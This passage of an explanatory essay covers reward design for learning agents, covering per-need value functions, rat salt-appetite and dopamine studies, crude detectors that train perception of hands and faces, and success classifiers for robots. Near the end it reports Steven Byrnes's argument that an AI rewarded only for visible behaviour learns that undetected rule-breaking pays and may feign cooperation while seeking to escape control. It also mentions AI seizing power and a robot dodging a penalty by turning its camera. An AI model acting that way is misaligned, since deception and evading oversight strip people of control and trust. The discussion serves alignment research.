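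This is supervised learning, which is usually faster than reinforcement learning because the target shows what the output should have been, while a reward shows only how well things went. The training signal must have a known meaning, as a force reading does, so hard-wired signals work well.

Unlike the innate detector for looming objects, the predictor has to learn from at least a few blows. But Byrnes points out that it can use concepts the brain has learned, such as "I am playing golf". A commenter suggests combining the two by giving the predictor's weights useful starting values. Byrnes doubts that the human brain does this, though he mentions a possible case in fruit flies. A robot's designer could easily set such values for a cue with a known input line, such as a proximity sensor.

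In Byrnes's wider theory, the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each trained on a different signal from the steering subsystem. One might predict a sweet taste and another goosebumps. Together they form a scorecard for whatever the person is seeing or thinking. Innate circuits can read this scorecard without facing the address problem, because each output has a fixed place and a meaning set by its training signal, even though the concepts feeding into it are learned. In the robot, fixed rules could stiffen the arm when the knock predictor's output is high and send the robot to its dock when the low-charge predictor's output is high.

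The theory is speculative, and Byrnes says that most of it is his own opinion, not a consensus in neuroscience. Implementing the scheme, however, requires only ordinary supervised learning and a way to extend the predictions beyond a fraction of a second, such as the temporal-difference update.

### Why stored values go wrong

A stored value can also be wrong because the robot's needs have changed. With the squared drive used earlier, a charge of 2 units gives a reward of 20 at battery level 4 and −4 at level 10. Suppose the robot has always docked at level 4, so the dock has a value of 20. If the robot then starts docking at level 10, the stored value is still 20 before the first visit. With a learning rate of 0.5, three visits at that level lower it to 8, then 2, then −1. When the battery next runs low, the value is still −1, so the robot may avoid the one place where it could recharge.

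The obvious solution is to add the battery gauge reading to the value function's inputs, so that the robot can learn one value for the dock when its charge is low and another when it is full. This often works well enough for a battery, because the charge passes through its whole range every day. But the robot has to experience the dock at many charge levels, and the network can only extrapolate to levels it has never reached. Rats seem to cope better with internal states they have never experienced.

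### The salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a rat could suddenly want something it had only ever found disgusting. They used salt because laboratory rats have never been short of it.

Twelve rats each had an implanted tube that delivered liquid directly into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of one wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats did not have to press a lever to get the liquid. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some stayed pressed against the far wall.

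Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats ran up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever became partly repulsive again.

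The rats must have stored something about the outcome, such as its saltiness, and evaluated it according to their current need. If they had stored only a single value for the lever, temporal-difference learning would have kept that value negative until they tasted the salt again and found it pleasant.

The result may not extend to every kind of learning. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats learned an action that produced salt but, when later deprived of salt, did not perform it until they had tasted salt while deprived. They suggest that the results differ because the lever is a distinctive cue. They also acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a lever as attractive.

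*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces the idea that a cue's attraction depends on the state of the body to the psychologist Frederick Toates in the 1980s, before this experiment. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) expressed the idea mathematically, with a factor κ for the current state. Multiplying a negative value by a κ above 1 would make it more negative, so Robinson and Berridge instead add the logarithm of κ to the learned value. If the lever's value is −3, it stays at −3 when κ is 1, because log 1 is 0, and rises to about 1.6 when κ is 100. But a single κ for all cues would also raise the value of the third lever, which the rats ignored, so κ has to be specific to salt.

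### A separate value for each need

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simpler way to get the same flexibility. The agent learns a separate value function for each type of reward and combines them only when it has to choose. If rᵢ is the amount of reward type i, such as grams of salt, each value function has its own error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(current state)

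The overall value is a weighted sum, where mᵢ is the current need for reward type i:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

The need can be defined as the setpoint minus the current level, which makes it negative when there is a surplus. Suppose the salt lever predicts 10 units of salt and the sugar lever 10 units of sugar. With a need of −1 for salt and 1 for sugar, the salt lever is worth −10 and the sugar lever 10. If the need for salt rises to 2, the salt lever is immediately worth 20, although the rat has learned nothing new.

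The table robot could keep one value function for charge and another for cooling its motors. The dock supplies charge but warms the motors slightly. A cold pantry cools the motors, but driving there uses some charge.

| Place | Value for charge | Value for cooling | Total, battery low (weights 3 and 0.5) | Total, motors hot (weights 0.5 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 6 | −1 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Pantry | −1 | 5 | −0.5 | 14.5 |

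The robot would choose the dock in the first case and the pantry in the second. It would not have to relearn anything when its needs changed, and could use both value functions even for a combination of needs it had never experienced.

Millidge and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with three objects, only one of which was valuable at any time. When the valuable object changed, their agent adapted much faster than an ordinary temporal-difference learner. It did about as well as a successor representation, an established method that stores how often each state leads to every other state. The successor representation can handle any change in reward, but here it had to store 1,296 numbers, compared with 108 for the separate value functions. With separate value functions, though, the designer has to specify the types of reward in advance.

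The weighted sum also has two weaknesses that would matter in a real robot. It applies the current weights to all future rewards, so a robot with a low battery would weight the second and third charges as heavily as the first, even though the first might fill the battery. Each value function also predicts reward under the behaviour the robot had while learning. If the robot usually drove past the dock, the hallway will have a low value for charge, even though a robot with a low battery could turn in and dock. Millidge and colleagues found that their agents still needed some retraining after each change, which they attribute to values that were only approximately learned.

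The linear weighting is itself an approximation. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, derive it from a squared drive. If the level is m units below its setpoint and rises by r, the exact benefit is

mr − r²/2

and the weighted version keeps only the first term. At battery level 4 with a setpoint of 10, a charge of 2 is worth 12 by the approximation and 10 exactly. A charge of 12 would be worth 72 by the approximation but 0 exactly, because it would leave the battery as far above the setpoint as it had been below. The designer should therefore use the weighted sum only when each meal or charge is small compared with the need.

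It is uncertain whether rats use a method like this. Millidge and colleagues have to assume that the brain has a built-in value function for salt. A rat could instead remember that the lever leads to a salty taste and then evaluate that taste in its current state, which is closer to Robinson and Berridge's own explanation. In Byrnes's account, a predictor signals that salt is coming, and an innate circuit that detects the sodium shortage overrides the lever's bad overall value. All three mechanisms would produce the behaviour seen in the experiment.

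### Dopamine and sodium appetite

According to the leading theory, dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the prediction error δ. In recordings from untrained animals, these neurons respond to an unexpected reward. After training, they respond to the cue instead of the reward, because the cue has made the reward predictable.

Van Swieten and Bogacz describe experiments by Cone and colleagues in which the dopamine response to a cue for salt depended on rats' need for sodium. Each rat was either short of sodium or in sodium balance during training, and again either short or in balance during testing, which gave four groups. The dopamine response moved to the cue only in rats that were short of sodium in both phases. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts the same response in all four groups, because its error doesn't depend on need.

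Van Swieten and Bogacz multiply the error by the need, m, giving δ = m(r − V), and multiply by m again when they update V. They set m to 2 for depleted rats and 0.2 for balanced ones. Because m is applied twice, learning is 100 times faster in the depleted state. With r at 0.5, V reaches about 0.5 in depleted training. The table is based on the assumption that V stays near 0 in balanced training.

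| State in training | State in testing | Model's response to cue | Model's response to salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 0 | 0.1 |
| Balanced | Depleted | 0 | 1 |
| Depleted | Balanced | 0.1 | 0 |
| Depleted | Depleted | 1 | 0 |

The large responses occur in the same places as in the rats. However, the model seems to conflict with the salt lever experiment, where rats trained in the balanced state had clearly learned what the lever predicted. A possible explanation, which is my own, is that very salty water is far from neutral to a balanced rat. If m were −1 instead of 0.2, the rat would still learn quickly, because the update depends on m². Testing this would require recording dopamine during training with salt water of different strengths.

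The response can also change from a decrease to an increase. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that when rats tasted salt under normal conditions, their dopamine neuron activity fell below baseline. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks than those previously seen with sugar.

In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) used the drive-reduction reward instead. They fitted simulated agents to the drinking behaviour of depleted rats, then compared the agents' prediction errors with dopamine measurements they had not used in the fitting. The prediction errors shrank over ten squirts of salt, as the dopamine responses did. The errors were large for sodium and lithium salts, which taste alike to rats, and absent or slightly negative for potassium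 salt.

This is a stricter test than fitting the model to dopamine directly, but it compares only the relative sizes of the responses, because Duriez and colleagues scaled both sets to the same starting height. They report no significant differences between the agents and the rats, but one comparison used just five rats, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Their agents also predict that depleted rats given only lithium salt will at first drink it and then learn that it doesn't help, which future experiments could test.

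The evidence that the brain keeps a separate value for each need comes from rewards other than sodium. These sodium results don't show it, because Duriez and colleagues' agents learned one value per action, and van Swieten and Bogacz modelled only one need. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey that received juice or banana, and found that the responses of seven depended on the type of reward as well as its value. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two types. They also modelled an experiment in which rats ate their fill of one food. The dopamine response to the lever for that food was weaker on the next trial, before the rats had tasted the food again. The model reproduced this, though Millidge and colleagues fitted the needs to the data. They acknowledge that 19 neurons from one monkey are a small basis for a theory of the brain.

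### Telling a secondary reward from a primary one

A learned cue can be as attractive as the reward it predicts, so watching an animal or robot approach something doesn't reveal whether the attraction is hard-wired or learned. The standard test is to remove the suspected hard-wired reward and keep presenting the cue, for example by unplugging a robot's charging dock. A learned reward gradually loses its appeal under this test, so if the robot never stops visiting the dock, the designer has probably included a reward for docking itself.

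The test can mislead if it is too short. On the day of the salt test, Robinson and Berridge presented the salt lever ten times without salt, and the rats stayed at least as interested in it as they were at the start. Someone who stopped there might have concluded that the lever was a primary reward. Testing the same rats after their sodium was restored gives a better answer, because the lever attracted them less once they no longer needed salt.

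Avoidance can keep a robot from correcting an outdated prediction. If the robot pulls its arm away at every chime, it will never discover that the owner has repaired the dishwasher door, so it will keep predicting a knock. To test the prediction, the designer has to hold the arm in place for several chimes or make the robot explore occasionally.

Sometimes researchers need to separate two possible rewards instead of removing one. Many psychologists once thought that infants love their mothers because mothers supply milk, which would make the mother a secondary reward. Harry Harlow tested this in *The Nature of Love* (1958) with infant rhesus monkeys separated from their mothers. He gave eight infants access to two artificial mothers each, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. For four of the infants, only the wire mother gave milk, and for the other four, only the cloth mother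 did.

Both groups of infants spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother than to the wire one. If attachment came from feeding, the four infants fed by the wire mother should have preferred her, but they went to her to drink and then returned to the cloth mother. Frightened infants also ran to the cloth mother. Harlow concluded that soft contact was rewarding in itself.

The experiment rules out milk as the source of the attachment, but it does not show that every feature of the cloth mother was a primary reward. The infants had presumably learned to recognise her by sight because her appearance predicted the feel of the cloth. A designer could build a robot the same way, with a fixed reward for gentle pressure on its touch sensors and a value function that learns which people and objects provide that pressure.

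### Why prediction adds no new objective

The robot can learn to value almost anything that predicts its reward, including a clear table. Suppose the owner keeps the dock switched off and turns it on for an hour whenever the table is clear. The robot's value function will learn that a clear table leads to charge, and its network may develop features for recognising one. For a while, the robot will seem to want to clear tables.

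The robot's objective is still charge. When its battery is full, it doesn't need charge, so a clear table has no value to it and it leaves the dishes where they are. If it can clear the table faster by pushing the plates onto the floor, or can reach the dock's switch itself, it values those methods at least as much as putting the dishes away. If the owner starts leaving the dock on all day, clearing the table no longer affects charging, and the robot has no reason to do it.

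A value function predicts the total of the hard-wired rewards. If a robot's rewards depend only on battery charge and knocks, two ways of behaving that bring the same charge and knocks at the same times have the same value, even if one leaves the table clean and the other leaves it covered in dishes. More training doesn't change this, and neither do separate value functions for each need or a thousand short-term predictors, as long as they only predict the existing rewards. To make the robot value a clean table in its own right, the designer has to change the reward function, for example by feeding the output of a learned predictor back into it.

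## Using crude detectors to train perception and extend the reward

Before a designer can feed a learned predictor back into the reward, the predictor must recognise something useful. For things such as hands or people, the designer can start with a crude detector, a simple fixed rule that needs no training and finds some instances but makes many mistakes. The designer then trains a network on the pictures the rule picks out, and the network can become far more accurate than the rule.

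### Finding hands by what they move

Infants learn to recognise hands within months, although hands are small, change shape constantly and rarely stand out in a scene. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learned to find hands in video without labelled examples. It started with a fixed rule for detecting "mover" events, in which something moves into a still part of the image and changes what was there.

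The program divides each frame into cells of 30 × 30 pixels. It records a mover event when a cell goes through this sequence:

1. The cell is still for at least 2 seconds.
2. Motion flows into the cell and out again within 1 second.
3. The cell is still for another 2 seconds or more.
4. The cell now looks different from before.

A hand that picks up a cup completes the sequence, but a ball that rolls across the table usually fails at the last step because the table looks the same afterwards. The rule only compares motion and brightness in small patches of the image, so it needs no concept of a hand or even of an object. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) think genes could specify such a circuit, since the frog's retina contains a kind of bug detector.

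At each mover event, the program cut out a larger patch around the cell and tracked it for 2 seconds to capture the hand in other poses. It collected 2,500 mover patches as examples of hands and 2,500 random nearby patches as counterexamples, then trained a standard image classifier on them. Ullman and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the patches.

| How the program chose patches | Share of 2,500 patches showing a hand |
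|---|---|
| Regions likely to contain a whole object | 0.2% |
| Regions that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Regions with a lot of motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

The comparison is a little unfair to plain motion, because half of its patches came from a video of people walking without touching anything, in which the mover rule found no events. But the gap is large, and it carried over to the classifiers. When each classifier reported only its most confident detections, enough to cover 2% of the hands, the one trained on movers was right 91% of the time and the one trained on motion 27%.

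An infant could also learn to recognize hands by watching its own. To test this, Ullman and colleagues trained a classifier on video from cameras close to two adults' heads. On other people's freely moving hands, its most confident detections were right about 15% of the time, compared with 97% for the classifier trained on movers. On hands handling objects, it never reached 5%. Presumably a hand looks too different from its owner's viewpoint.

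The evidence that children use the mover cue is indirect. Infants notice when one object sets another in motion, and they look longer at hands that are doing something. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* (Linka, Sensoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that five-year-olds spend a larger share of their viewing time than adults do on hands and on objects that someone is touching. However, in the paper's statistical model, the children's lack of interest in text accounts for most of the differences.

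### From hands to gaze

The first classifier made few false detections but found only 2% of the hands, mostly grasping hands. Ullman and colleagues added a second classifier that locates a hand from the rest of the body rather than from its appearance, following a chain of features from the face through the shoulder and arm.

The two classifiers then trained each other. Suppose the program has not been trained on fists, but the person's arm is in a familiar pose. The body classifier finds the fist at the end of the arm, and the appearance classifier learns what a fist looks like. The appearance classifier can then find fists at the end of arms in unfamiliar poses, and the body classifier learns those poses. In each round, the program retrained both classifiers on its most confident detections, using the top 2% in the first round, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. After three rounds,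 the combined detector performed nearly as well as one trained on hands that people had labelled.

All this took about 65 minutes of video, including the part on gaze. The researchers tested the hand detector on a video left out of training, but the eight videos used in this test showed only four people, against two backgrounds. The person in the test video had therefore probably appeared in a training video too, so the test gives little evidence of how well the detector works on new people.

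The gaze experiment did test the program on strangers. Eight actors each moved objects around a table about 50 times. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so at the start of each mover event the program stored the face along with the direction from the face to the event. To judge where a new face was looking, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions, giving more weight to closer matches. Trained on seven actors and tested on the eighth, it was nearly as accurate as two adults who judged the same cropped faces.

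Two details make the gaze result less impressive. The researchers dropped 80 of the 887 test images because the face detector failed or both adults misjudged the direction by more than 30 degrees. The program also relied on a ready-made face detector, which engineers normally train on labelled faces. Ullman and colleagues justify this by noting that infants seem to detect faces before they can follow a gaze.

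### How a learner can surpass its teacher

Marblestone and colleagues call training signals of this kind "bootstrap cost functions". A cost function is the score that training is meant to reduce. They raise the obvious question of how a network that learns from a crude detector's output can become any better than the detector.

They give two answers. The first is that the network can use different cues from its teacher. A classifier that goes by appearance can find a hand lying still on a table, which the motion rule cannot. The second is that several detectors can correct one another, as the appearance and body classifiers did.

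Training also averages out many of the detector's errors. Suppose the table robot's force rule registers 80% of real collisions and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless movements. The robot saves a camera image before each movement and labels it with the rule's output. Images with a table edge in the arm's way get the label "collision" 80% of the time, and images with a clear path get it 10% of the time. A network that learns to predict the label will output about 0.8 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second. With a warning threshold of 0.5, the network classifies both kinds correctly, even though the rule mislabeled a fifth of the table-edge images.

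This works only if the rule's mistakes are unrelated to what the camera records. A firm push on a stiff drawer sets off the force rule nearly every time, so nearly every picture of the drawer gets the label "collision". The network learns to predict a collision when the drawer is in view, and training on more pictures strengthens the error. To correct it, the designer needs another source of information, such as a record of how hard the robot was commanded to push.

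Ullman and colleagues predict a mistake of this kind in animals. If young monkeys regularly saw a mechanical device moving objects, the brain regions that specialise in hands might also come to represent the device.

### When two detectors share their mistakes

A second detector helps only if it makes mistakes at different times from the first. Suppose the designer gives the robot two detectors for people, one for face-like patterns and one for voice-like sounds. Each is right 80% of the time, whether or not a person is there. The robot keeps a moment as a training example only when the two detectors agree.

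If two rules are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of moments (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Out of 1,000 moments, they agree on 680 and are right on 640 of those, so 94% of the labels they agree on are correct.

But a television shows faces and produces voices, so it makes both rules wrong at once. Suppose something like this happens in 10% of moments, and in the rest each rule is independently wrong one time in nine. Each rule is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of its errors now come from moments that make both rules wrong.

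| Errors | Moments when the rules agree | Correct labels among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 680 | 640 | 94% |
| Half shared | 822 | 711 | 86% |
| All shared | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

As the two rules share more of their errors, they agree more often and their labels get worse. Almost constant agreement therefore doesn't prove that the rules are accurate, so a designer who sees it should check a sample of the labels by hand.

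False alarms do more damage when the target is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 image patches show a hand. A rule that catches 80% of hands and wrongly accepts 20% of everything else selects 800 hands and 19,800 other patches, so only 4% of the selected patches show hands. A rule that catches 10% of hands but accepts only 0.05% of everything else selects 100 hands and about 50 other patches, so 67% show hands. The second rule is better for training, even though it misses 90% of hands, because the network can learn to find the others later. The mover rule is closer to the second rule.

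### Newborns and face-like patterns

The best-studied candidate for a crude detector in people is the one for faces. Marblestone and colleagues suggest a rule that detects two dark dots above a line. According to *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024), newborn babies prefer to look at three dark shapes arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and researchers have reported a bias towards faces within minutes of birth.

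Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* that most of the babies in these studies had already been looking around for several hours, so they could have learned the pattern from real faces. Newly hatched chicks allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can keep them from seeing any face, and they also prefer the face-like pattern. Kobylkov and Vallortigara recorded neurons in the brains of such chicks that responded strongly to this pattern and much less to an upside-down or lopsided version.

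Monkeys raised without seeing any faces provide evidence against an innate face detector. They did not develop the usual face regions in the cortex and showed no interest in faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that the innate detector may lie below the cortex, and that such long deprivation could have disrupted normal development. Direct evidence for a detector below the cortex is mixed. Neurons in the superior colliculus and pulvinar of monkeys respond quickly to face-like patterns, but respond just as well when the patterns are upside down.

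The babies may also be responding to something simpler than a face. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes the "top-heavy" hypothesis, that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half. Kobylkov and Vallortigara doubt that this explanation is enough, because brain recordings from newborns show no general preference for top-heavy patterns, and contrast, symmetry and the outline of the head all affect the response. The answer matters less for training, since a top-heavy rule would still select many faces if faces are the most common top-heavy things in a baby's surroundings.

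*Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that most studies with still images find no preference for faces between one and three months of age, and that the preference seen in newborns reappears after about three and a half months. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson explained this pattern with two mechanisms, CONSPEC and CONLEARN. CONSPEC is innate and directs the newborn's gaze to faces. CONLEARN starts out unspecialised, becomes tuned to faces through experience and then takes over.

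This is what we would expect if a crude detector trains a better one. But the gap might partly reflect how hard it is to test very young babies, who are often tired or fussy. The studies also don't show that the early preference trains the later skill.

### The dispute over fetuses

A preference for face-like patterns before birth would have to arise without experience of real faces. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, tested 39 fetuses in the last third of pregnancy. They shone three red dots through the mother's abdomen, moved them slowly to one side, and used ultrasound to see whether the fetus turned its head to follow. Each fetus saw the dots five times in a face-like pattern and five times with that pattern inverted. Science News' *For humans, the appeal of looking at faces starts before birth* (2017) reports that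 the fetuses turned their heads in 40 of the 195 trials with the face-like pattern, and less often for the inverted one.

The following year, *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception* (Scheel et al., 2018) challenged the study's method and analysis. The Daily Beast's *The viral fetuses recognize faces theory is wrong* gives the details. When the results are counted by fetus instead of by head turn, only 21 of the 39 fetuses turned towards the upright pattern more than the inverted one. The mother's tissue may also have blurred the triangles into egg-shaped blobs, and nobody checked whether the fetuses had their eyes open.

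Reid's group replied that even a blob is heavier at the top or at the bottom, and that the fetuses must have seen the two patterns if they responded to them differently. The first point is a partial concession, since it supports a preference for top-heavy shapes at least as well as one for faces. Reid's group also corrected the averages in their original paper because of an error in a table, but the effect was still in the same direction.

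Later studies have not settled the matter. Nadja Reissland, one of the original co-authors, questioned the earlier results in 2020. Reissland, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *Testing fetal abilities*, tested fetuses at 33 weeks and found that the mother's mental health and the growth of the fetus affected the response. Donovan, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Fetal eye movements in response to a visual stimulus*, confirmed in 94 scans that light makes fetuses move their eyes as well as their heads, but this doesn't show a preference for any pattern.

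The best support comes from a separate group in Turin. *At First Sight* (Ronga, Poles and colleagues, 2025) recorded movements of the eye's lens, a more direct sign of looking than a head turn, and found more movements towards the face-like pattern throughout the last third of pregnancy. *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the study tested 60 fetuses, 20 each at 26, 31 and 37 weeks, and cautions that these groups are small. The Turin study compared only upright and inverted triangles, so it can't distinguish a preference for faces from a preference for top-heavy shapes.

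A preference at or soon after birth is therefore well established, but a preference before birth is plausible and unconfirmed. Confirming one would not prove that genes specify the rule. Computer modelling described in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* suggests that patterns of activity generated inside the developing brain could influence the rule.

### Robots that label their own images

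The table robot's force sensors provide more reliable labels than a face rule, because they detect contact directly. Suppose the robot takes ten pictures per second. After each hard knock, the program labels the 30 pictures from the previous 3 seconds "knock ahead". It labels pictures with no knock in the following 3 seconds "clear". A network trained on these labels learns to estimate the chance of a knock from a picture, so the robot can slow down while the jug is still half a metre away.

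The network also needs the robot's planned movement as an input, since a jug that is in danger from a fast sweep of the arm may be safe from a slow reach. The designer therefore stores that movement with each picture. Labels for grip can work the same way if the robot saves each picture just before it closes its fingers.

Unlike a value function, the knock predictor doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so the designer can change the penalty without retraining it.

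Robots have learned this way for about a decade. Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta had a robot arm attempt 50,000 grasps over 700 hours and trained a network on the outcomes. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Dhiraj Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta crashed a drone into objects 11,500 times. They labeled pictures from early in each flight as safe and pictures from just before the crash as dangerous. The network they trained on these pictures could then steer the drone away from obstacles.

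BADGR, a wheeled robot that Gregory Kahn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine described in 2020, collected 42 hours of data by driving itself around. It used its own sensors to label collisions and bumpy ground, and a network learned to predict both from a camera image and a planned sequence of movements. The robot learned that it could drive through tall grass, which a planner that only measures shapes would treat as an obstacle.

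Newer systems often start from pretrained vision. In Wild Visual Navigation (2023), Jonas Frey, Matías Mattamala and colleagues used features from an existing image network on a walking robot. While a person steered it for a few minutes, the robot compared its commanded speed with its actual speed and used the difference to learn which kinds of ground it could cross. The crude signal only has to identify which existing features matter to the robot, instead of training perception from scratch. The table robot could use the same approach and would need far fewer knocks.

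All of these labels concern contact and movement, so none of them identifies a dish.

### A reward for what no sensor detects

A knock predictor's estimate is soon checked against a sensor. Some things matter even when no sensor will ever register them, and *Reward Function Design* by Steven Byrnes proposes a way to reward these. In his example, genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, and the brain can attach a penalty to it, but genes can't build a detector for an unseen spider that a person has reason to believe is nearby. The two situations are equally bad for survival, but only their meaning is similar.

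A value function will at first treat the sight of a spider and the thought of a hidden one similarly. Suppose seeing the spider brings a reward of −10, and the resemblance gives the thought of a hidden spider a value of −8. No penalty arrives while the spider is out of sight, so this value fades towards zero, as any learned cue's value does when the reward stops following it. The person could then feel better about the spider by closing their eyes.

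Byrnes's solution is to put a learned predictor before the reward function, so that its output helps to determine the reward. He calls this generalization "upstream" of the reward, whereas a value function generalises "downstream" of it. If p is the predictor's estimate that a spider is present, the reward could be

R = −10p

If p is 0.8 for the hidden spider, the person receives a real penalty of −8 every time they think of it. The value function's estimate stays low because it is now correct.

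This only moves the problem back a step unless something protects the predictor. If the brain went on training it with the label "no spider" whenever no spider was visible, p would fade just as the value did. The predictor therefore has to learn only at certain times:

p ← p + αg(label − p)

Here g is 1 when the fixed detector can make an assessment and 0 otherwise. While g is 0, the predictor still affects the reward but does not change.

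Suppose the table robot loses 5 points whenever it moves its arm fast while a face-like pattern is in view. It could avoid the penalty by turning its camera to the wall. The penalty also wouldn't apply if a toddler walked behind it. An upstream predictor that has learned to recognise people and remembers who came into the kitchen might still give a probability p of 0.9 that someone is present, so the robot would lose 4.5 points for a fast movement wherever the camera was pointing.

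If the predictor learned only while the face rule was firing, it would get only examples of people being present and could learn to output 1 all the time, so it also needs examples of absence that the designer can trust, such as recordings from a locked, empty kitchen. If the underlying camera network keeps changing while the predictor stays fixed, the predictor's output can drift, for the same reason that a fixed threshold on a hidden unit stops working.

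### Byrnes's proposal for social instincts

Byrnes thinks human compassion works in roughly this way. In his sketch, the brainstem has fixed detectors for faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. These detectors train a predictor to respond to the presence of another person, and the predictor learns only while they are active. At other times it still responds to whatever it has learned to associate with people, including thoughts. Thinking about an absent friend can therefore activate the same mechanism as being in a room with them.

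In Byrnes's theory, this leads to two kinds of reward. "Sympathy Reward" responds to the belief that another person is happy or suffering, and "Approval Reward" responds to the belief that others think well of us. A thought is enough to trigger either one, so people can get Approval Reward just by imagining how they look to others. Byrnes suggests that many people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day and get a small reward each time, which we call pride.

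Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show why it matters when the predictor learns. An all-powerful being offers him worse and worse deals that harm distant aliens. By the tenth day, he could destroy a planet of billions in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, and nobody would ever find out. He would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour gets no penalty for harm that nobody detects. Each time it breaks a rule and gets away with it, it learns that doing so leads to reward. Byrnes expects this to end in an AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for opportunities to escape control.

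Some parts of this theory have much more support than others. Newborns and chicks attend to face-like patterns, and Ullman and colleagues showed that a fixed rule can train a much better detector. Everyone knows that thoughts can be pleasant or painful. But none of this evidence shows that the brain has a person predictor whose learning switches off when nobody is around, or that the predictor's output counts as reward. Byrnes calls his account oversimplified and incomplete. The theory is also harder to apply to the aliens. They have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so the predictor would have to generalise far beyond the cues that trained it.

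Commenters on Byrnes's post mostly offer alternatives rather than criticize this mechanism. One suggests making AI systems risk-averse and paying them for their work, so that a large gamble such as seizing power would not be worth it to them, whatever else they valued. This would spare the designer from having to find the concept of a person inside the network. Another commenter recommends mathematical definitions of safe goals. Byrnes replies that such definitions usually skip the hard step of identifying which variables in a learned model of the world stand for a human.

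Another commenter suggests searching for good social rewards in simulations with many agents. Byrnes agrees that the strengths of the drives would need testing, but he wants more theory first. He warns that such a process could produce an AI with compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

Another suggestion is for the agent to treat the reward as evidence about what is valuable instead of maximising it. An agent that knew its reward might be mistaken would have a reason to avoid actions it couldn't undo. This would suit a robot whose rule for detecting faces can also respond to wall sockets. Byrnes defines the reward function more narrowly, as whatever function serves as the reward in the learning algorithm.

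Byrnes acknowledges that under his own approach, an agent with upstream generalization tends to pursue a "diffuse soup" of things that resemble its original reward, and that designers may not be able to predict what it will include. The table robot might slow its arm for a doll or a framed portrait, which would be harmless, or fail to slow it for someone asleep under a blanket. Its designer would need to test the predictor on cases like these before letting it affect the reward.

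## Building a task reward on trained perception

People can identify a dish, but the robot's sensors and simple rules cannot. The designer can collect people's judgements as labels, demonstrations or comparisons, and fit a reward to them.

### From labels to a reward

For the cleared-table reward, the designer works through these steps:

1. Obtain a perceptual model, usually a pretrained image network that turns each camera image into a list of features, say 512 numbers.
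2. Collect a few hundred images from several kitchens and have a person mark each one "cleared" or "not cleared".
3. Fit a small classifier to the features. It computes p = σ(w · f + b), where f is the list of features, w and b are the fitted weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The robot earns 1 when p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.
4. Freeze both the network and the classifier, since the classifier can stop working if the representation under it changes.
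5. Test the frozen pair on kitchens that supplied no training images and on pictures chosen to fool it, such as plates under a napkin, plates moved to a chair, a cup behind the jug, or a camera facing the wall.
6. Train the agent, and keep looking at samples of the images that earn it a reward.

Step 5 takes many images. If the classifier raises no false alarm on 200 pictures of uncleared tables, the designer can only conclude that its false-alarm rate is probably below about 1.5% (3 divided by the number of pictures). The designer can easily collect more by leaving a plate on the table for an hour while the robot moves around. At ten images per second, this produces 36,000 pictures, and any that the classifier labels "cleared" is a mistake. Consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so the designer should keep changing the lighting and the dishes.

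The designer can distinguish a cleared table from one that was never set by requiring an earlier image from the same run to show dishes, or by training the classifier on short videos.

### Success classifiers

Robotics laboratories use much the same method. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it succeeds, which labels the images. A two-layer network on top of a pretrained one then learns in 100 training iterations to predict the label. For some tasks, the researchers recorded extra examples of false positives and false negatives. *PAKT* (2026) uses this method for four assembly tasks, with a frozen image network and a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. It uses a separate classifier for each task because success looks very different in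 each. A designer who also wanted the table robot to fold laundry would have to label new images.

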